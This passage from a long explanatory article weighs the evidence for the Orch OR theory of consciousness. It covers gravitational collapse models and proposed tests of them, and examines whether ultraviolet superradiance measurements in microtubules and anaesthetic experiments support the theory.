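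McQueen answers that Hameroff and Penrose could criticize Diósi's model, GRW and CSL in turn. These models are precise because they rely on existing concepts, and those concepts may be what leads to unwanted radiation and conflict with relativity. McQueen also raises the "tails" problem, in which an imperfect collapse never completely removes the rejected alternative, so a faint remnant of the dead cat persists alongside the live one. Given these difficulties, McQueen considers it reasonable to wait for better concepts before writing equations.

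That is a good reason to keep working on Penrose's idea, but it doesn't make the idea more likely to be true. Diósi's model predicts radiation, and the Gran Sasso experiment ruled out part of the model's range by not finding it. Penrose's version makes no comparable prediction, so the absence of radiation isn't evidence for it.

McQueen also names several other foundations on which Orch OR could fall back:

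- **GRW or CSL with a link to gravity.** These models have two adjustable constants, one for the rate of collapse and one for how tightly it confines a particle. Diósi replaced the first with a combination of known constants, which left only R0. McQueen faults the critics for not asking whether a second constant would rescue the theory, but does not calculate whether it would.
- **Diósi's frame-dragging model.** In 2019 Diósi suggested that collapse drags the surrounding spacetime along with it, in a way that restores the conservation of energy.

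Diósi's original model with an adjustable R0 also survives. Donadi and colleagues dislike this option because nothing in the physics explains the value of R0. McQueen is comfortable with determining a constant by experiment and regards the limit on R0 as the real achievement of the Gran Sasso work. But this version does little to help Orch OR, since McQueen accepts the critics' calculation that Orch OR would need far too much tubulin if the superposed positions are a nucleus's width apart.

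Diósi and Derakhshani have themselves been looking for further variants that existing data allow but that still predict a detectable signal (Foster, 2022, *Can We Feel What It's Like to Be Quantum?*). The second condition matters because theorists can keep adjusting collapse models to predict weaker radiation. Musser (2024), in *The quantum mind*, notes that Curceanu's experiments may never rule out objective collapse because the models leave so much "wiggle room".

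### Measuring the collapse time directly

Penrose does commit himself to the collapse time. An experiment that measured it would test his proposal without any assumption about jolts or radiation.

The mirror experiment that Penrose and three colleagues proposed in 2003 is designed to do this. A single photon can take two paths at once through the apparatus, and on one of them it pushes the mirror. This puts the mirror in a superposition of moving and staying still. The mirror sits on a springy arm, so after a full swing the two alternatives coincide again. The photon's two paths then interfere with each other if the superposition has survived, but not if it has collapsed.

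If superpositions regularly lasted much longer than the predicted 2 to 13 milliseconds, that would contradict Penrose's formula, whether or not collapse is retroactive. At a constant collapse rate, fewer than 1% of superpositions should survive for five times the average lifetime. Diósi could respond by choosing a larger R0, but Penrose could not, because his rule fixes R0 for each material.

A positive result would be harder to interpret, since ordinary decoherence also destroys interference. Experimenters would have to show that the superposition's lifetime changes with the mirror's mass and displacement as the formula predicts, and that stray gas and heat cannot explain the loss of interference.

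Experiments were far from this goal when Donadi and colleagues reviewed them in 2020. Physicists had put rubidium atoms into superpositions half a metre wide, but each atom weighs only 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ kg. The heaviest molecules that had shown interference weighed about 4 × 10⁻²³ kg and had a radius of one nanometre. The formula gives them a collapse time of roughly 30,000 years, so those experiments could not have detected gravitational collapse. Musser reported in January 2024 that Penrose's hypothesis had still not been corroborated, and no experiment appears to have reached the predicted collapse time by 2026.

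Fuentes and Penrose favour using a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of ultracold atoms, instead of a mirror. Fuentes argues that such a cloud is very sensitive to gravity, but condensates typically have too little mass to collapse quickly. Each atom's quantum state extends over the whole cloud, so E_G is roughly GM²/R for a cloud of mass M and radius R in two separate places. A million rubidium atoms in a cloud 10 micrometres in radius would take about 25 years to collapse. Collapse within a second would require around 3 × 10¹⁰ atoms, but condensates typically hold thousands to millions.

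By October 2023 Penrose, Fuentes and the experimental physicist Philippe Bouyer had raised $2 million for a condensate experiment on the early stages of collapse. They needed another $4 million and expected the work to take about five years once funded, so they could not have expected a result before late 2028. Success would support the formula that Penrose shares with Diósi but would not show that collapse is retroactive. Penrose has proposed a separate test of retroactivity using LARES, an Italian satellite covered in mirrors.

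## Whether light emission from microtubules supports Orch OR

Orch OR needs microtubules that can hold quantum states, whether or not gravity causes collapse. Its defenders now support this part of the theory mainly with measurements of light from microtubules. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues reported that tryptophan re-emits more of the light it absorbs when tubulin assembles into microtubules. They attributed the increase to superradiance, a collective form of emission.

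### Superradiance and quantum yield

Light-absorbing molecules that sit close together can share a single excitation. When two identical molecules share one, each emits a wave 1/√2 as strong as that of a single, fully excited molecule. If the two waves are in step, they add up to √2 times the strength of the single molecule's wave. Intensity is proportional to the square of the wave's strength, so the pair emits its photon twice as fast as a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. If the waves are exactly out of step, they cancel and the pair cannot emit at all, which is the extreme case of subradiance.

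N molecules in a space much smaller than the wavelength of the light they emit can emit up to N times as fast as one molecule. In longer structures, waves from distant parts fall out of phase, so the speedup levels off.

The emission rates of all the shared states have the same total as those of the separate molecules. For the pair, the rates are 2γ and zero, where γ is the rate of a single molecule. Superradiance therefore raises the average emission only if excitations occupy bright states more often than dark ones. In models of microtubules, excitations occupy bright states slightly more often because the brightest states have some of the lowest energies.

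Babcock and colleagues measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample emits again as fluorescence:

QY = Γ / (Γ + Γ_nr)

Here Γ is the average rate at which excited molecules emit light, and Γ_nr is the rate at which they lose energy in other ways, such as by releasing heat. Superradiance raises the yield by increasing Γ, but anything that reduces Γ_nr also raises the yield.

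### The 2024 simulations and measurements

Babcock and colleagues built virtual microtubules using the positions and orientations of tubulin's eight tryptophans from a published protein structure. The largest models contained more than 100,000 tryptophans. One modelled a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps to organise cell division. Its brightest state emitted light about 4,000 times as fast as a single tryptophan. They extrapolated a figure of about 7,000 times for large bundles of microtubules in nerve fibres.

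These figures are for tryptophans that all have the same excitation energy, but in a real protein the surroundings shift each one's energy slightly. Random shifts comparable to the thermal energy at room temperature cut the centriole's greatest enhancement from about 3,600 to about 20. The predicted quantum yield hardly changed, because the emission strength of the brightest state spread to others of similar energy. Babcock and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that the yield is a poor measure of how strong the superradiance is.

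The researchers dissolved tubulin and ready-made microtubules from pig brains and compared how much light each sample absorbed and emitted. Tryptophan accounts for almost all the absorption at 295 nanometres, but at 280 nanometres another amino acid, tyrosine, absorbs about half the light, so they corrected for its share.

| Sample | Tryptophan quantum yield at 280 nm (%) | Tryptophan quantum yield at 295 nm (%) |
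|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 1.1 |
| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 1.3 |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 1.6 |

The yield is 66% higher in microtubules than in tubulin at 280 nanometres, and 35% higher at 295. The second comparison is cleaner but less certain, because the difference of 3.8 percentage points has a combined uncertainty of about 2.1 points.

The microtubule yields also depend on a correction for scattering. Microtubules scatter ultraviolet light, and an instrument that measures only transmitted light counts the scattered light as absorbed. Babcock and colleagues estimated the scattering at longer wavelengths and extrapolated to the ultraviolet. The yield at 280 nanometres is 15.7% without the correction and 19.5% with it, and the table gives the average.

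Babcock and colleagues did not measure how long the fluorescence lasts, and they caution that such measurements are needed to complement the yields. Lifetimes could distinguish the two explanations. If superradiance caused the whole increase at 280 nanometres, the radiative decay rate Γ would have risen by about 80%, and the excited states' lifetime would be about 8% shorter. If a fall in the nonradiative rate Γ_nr caused it, the lifetime would be about 66% longer. Babcock and colleagues point out that tryptophan's fluorescence does not fade at a single rate, which makes Γ hard to extract, but the two explanations still predict lifetime changes in opposite directions.

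The article's main text does not mention consciousness or Orch OR. It suggests that superradiance might protect cells by re-emitting harmful ultraviolet energy, or carry signals along nerve fibres.

### An increase larger than the model predicts

The measured increase is much larger than superradiance should produce. In *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, Gassab and Craddock (2026) used the same kind of model and found that assembly into microtubules should raise the yield by about 5%. Babcock and colleagues measured increases 7 and 13 times as large. If the model is right, something other than superradiance caused most of the increase.

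Babcock and colleagues consider a fall in Γ_nr unlikely because tubulin has a lower yield than free tryptophan, which suggests that putting tryptophan into a protein increases its losses. But assembly changes tryptophan's surroundings again, and this second change could reduce the losses. Babcock and colleagues also note that tryptophan's yield ranges across proteins from about a tenth of its value in water to nearly three times that value. Local effects of this size could easily account for the increase in yield.

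Craddock belongs to the group that Hameroff and Penrose assembled to test Orch OR, so the new study does not come from an opponent of the theory. Gassab and Craddock also repeated the yield measurements. At 280 nanometres, microtubules again had a higher yield than tubulin, by 6% without a correction for scattering and 47% with it. At 295 nanometres, the microtubules' yield was 59% lower than tubulin's without the correction and 13% higher with it. Gassab and Craddock conclude that their data cannot establish whether microtubules have a higher or lower yield than tubulin at 295 nanometres, the wavelength at which a model of tryptophan alone is easiest to test.

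To account for the flexing of real tubulin, they also simulated microtubules built from 3,100 snapshots of a moving protein. The maximum enhancement was much smaller than in a rigid structure, although the yield barely changed. Energy shifts may also be larger than Babcock and colleagues assumed. Gassab and Craddock cite shifts measured in a photosynthetic protein that are about four times as large as those that reduced the centriole's enhancement to 20.

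One result fits the model somewhat better. When Gassab and Craddock added one free tryptophan per tubulin, the microtubules' yield fell by 11% at 280 nanometres and 16% at 295, while the model predicted 9%. But with a quarter as much tryptophan, the yield fell by 7% to 8%, while the model predicted less than 2%. They could not tell where the added molecules went, and ordinary quenching, in which a nearby molecule takes away the energy, could also lower the yield.

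### The case that Hameroff and Wiest make

Hameroff's web page on his two-step test relies on a 2019 model of superradiance by Celardo and colleagues instead of the 2024 measurements. Hameroff concludes there that superradiance and similar effects "support Orch OR, and could be essential for consciousness".

The 2024 results strengthen this argument. If many tryptophans share an excitation at room temperature, and the effect grows with the size of the structure, temperature alone is not enough reason to dismiss quantum states in microtubules.

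In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, the neuroscientist Michael Wiest (2025) calls the yield measurements "direct evidence" of superradiance. This is a stronger claim than Babcock and colleagues make, who write that their results "point toward superradiant emission". Like Hagan and colleagues, Wiest suggests that the cell's energy supply might sustain quantum states, but the 2024 experiment could not test this because its samples were purified proteins without a metabolism.

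Wiest also cites brain scans in which Kerskens and Pérez found a signal that varied with wakefulness and short-term memory. They interpret it as evidence of entanglement, which another researcher disputes. Even if they are right, the signal does not show that the entangled state is in microtubules.

Wiest wrote in *Penrose’s theory of consciousness supported by new quantum evidence* (2026) that the temperature objection "was never conclusive". He accepts that quantum effects occur in all matter but usually average out at larger scales, and that computing with them requires coordinating very large numbers of atoms. By this standard, collective emission is more relevant than ordinary fluorescence, but the state must also last. The brightest states in Babcock and colleagues' models last a few hundred femtoseconds (a few times 10⁻¹³ seconds). Tegmark's much-disputed estimate of the lifetime of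 a different state in microtubules was about 10⁻¹³ seconds, so superradiance could be real without contradicting it.

Because Hameroff counts ordinary fluorescence toward his first step, microtubules would have passed it without the 2024 study. Under a stricter definition that requires a collective state, the evidence is suggestive, and lifetimes still need to be measured.

Superradiance is also a poor marker of consciousness, because the models predict it in many structures. *Quantum-enhanced photoprotection in neuroprotein architectures emerges from collective light-matter interactions* (2024), from the same Howard University laboratory as Babcock, finds strongly superradiant states in simulated amyloid fibrils, the protein clumps associated with Alzheimer's disease. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* notes that microtubules occur in plant cells and in brain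 regions with no known role in consciousness.

### Tests with anaesthetics

For the second step, Hameroff's group ran two experiments with anaesthetics. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the work, the team registered its protocol and predictions in advance.

In the first study, *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues measured how far energy travels from one tryptophan to another. They added a dye that drains energy from nearby tryptophans and calculated the distance from the change in fluorescence lifetime. In microtubules it was 6.6 nanometres, less than the 8-nanometre length of one tubulin dimer. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced it to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively.

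Musser reports that the energy travelled further than classical calculations predicted, which Gregory Scholes, one of the study's leaders, attributed to "some kind of quantum resonance". *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* goes further and treats the anaesthetic result as direct evidence that the drugs affect quantum properties. But it also gives Kalra and colleagues' explanation that the drugs change how the surroundings screen electric forces between tryptophans. This would reduce energy transfer whether or not the tryptophans share a long-lived quantum state.

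The second experiment took place in Aristide Dogariu's laboratory at the University of Central Florida. Hameroff reports that tubulin and microtubules kept glowing after brief pulses of blue light, an effect called delayed luminescence. Tubulin took hundreds of milliseconds to re-emit half the light, and microtubules took more than a second. Etomidate and isoflurane shortened the glow, but a structurally related anticonvulsant that is not an anaesthetic did not. This control is useful, but it is only one drug, and it may have had no effect because it binds elsewhere or not at all. Hameroff wrote that the group was preparing both studies for publication, but no paper on the anaesthetic results from Dogariu's laboratory appears to have followed.

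Hameroff attributes the glow to superradiance, but superradiance makes emission faster. A one-second glow lasts more than a trillion times longer than emission from the brightest states in the models. Blue is also the wrong colour, since a blue photon carries only about 60% of the energy of the 280-nanometre photons that excite tryptophan in those models.

Subradiance slows emission, and Babcock and colleagues calculate that the darkest states in their model would take tens of seconds to emit, but this figure excludes energy lost without emitting light. Their value for the rate of that loss in tryptophan, Γ_nr, corresponds to a lifetime of about 0.3 nanoseconds, and their model applies it to every shared state. Nearly all the energy in a dark state would therefore turn into heat long before the state could emit. A more ordinary possible explanation for the glow is phosphorescence, in which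 an excited molecule becomes trapped in a state from which it can emit only slowly.

Neither experiment has shown the match with potency that Hameroff hoped to find. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, notes that only computer models have shown such a match so far. Kalra and colleagues tested both drugs at 50 micromolar and found similar effects, although etomidate anaesthetises patients at a far lower concentration than isoflurane. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes repeating Babcock and colleagues' measurements with several doses of anaesthetic to see whether the increase in yield disappears and returns. Nobody has done this yet, so the second step remains untested for the result that defenders cite most.

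Wiest's laboratory tested the link between microtubules and anaesthesia in animals. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under isoflurane after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules. The experiment measured only behaviour, not quantum effects, so the result suggests at most that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules.

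### From shared light to gravitational collapse

Even conclusive evidence of superradiance would not show that microtubules hold the state that Orch OR requires. The most obvious mismatch is in time. A single tryptophan in Babcock and colleagues' model takes 1.9 nanoseconds on average to emit a photon if it loses energy in no other way. The 25-millisecond example of a conscious moment is 13 million times longer, and superradiance increases the difference by making emission faster.

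*Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about quantum correlations between tryptophans. In its simulations, superradiant states quickly lose these correlations to the environment. Subradiant states keep them longer, but disorder limits how far the correlations spread. Orch OR needs a lasting quantum state across many neurons, so superradiance gives it little support and it would have to rely on subradiance.

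It is also unclear how much of the effect is specifically quantum. When a network holds one excitation, the models describe it with the equation

iħ dc_n/dt = Σ_m H_nm c_m

where c_n is the amplitude for finding the excitation on tryptophan n. The matrix H contains each molecule's energy, the coupling between molecules and the loss of energy as light. Classical physics gives an equation of the same form for tiny antennas that drive one another through the waves they emit, with c_n as the strength of each antenna's oscillation. The fast and slow emission rates come out the same. Measuring a superradiant rate would therefore show that the tryptophans oscillate in step, but it would not by itself prove that they are in a quantum superposition.

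Orch OR also needs a superposition of displaced masses. In a shared excitation, the alternatives differ in which tryptophan holds the energy, so any two alternatives differ in just two molecules. Even if all of the roughly 30 carbon, nitrogen and oxygen nuclei in those two molecules were displaced by a nuclear width, Hameroff and Penrose's estimate of 10⁻⁴⁷ J per nucleus would give E_G ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ J, and the superposition would take about 10,000 years to collapse.

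More excitations would shorten this time, but Babcock and colleagues considered only one at a time because cells produce so little ultraviolet light. Hameroff traces the quantum vibrations in microtubules to electric oscillations at terahertz frequencies, about a thousandth the frequency of ultraviolet light. Those oscillations don't require tubulin to absorb an ultraviolet photon, and the fluorescence experiments did not measure them.
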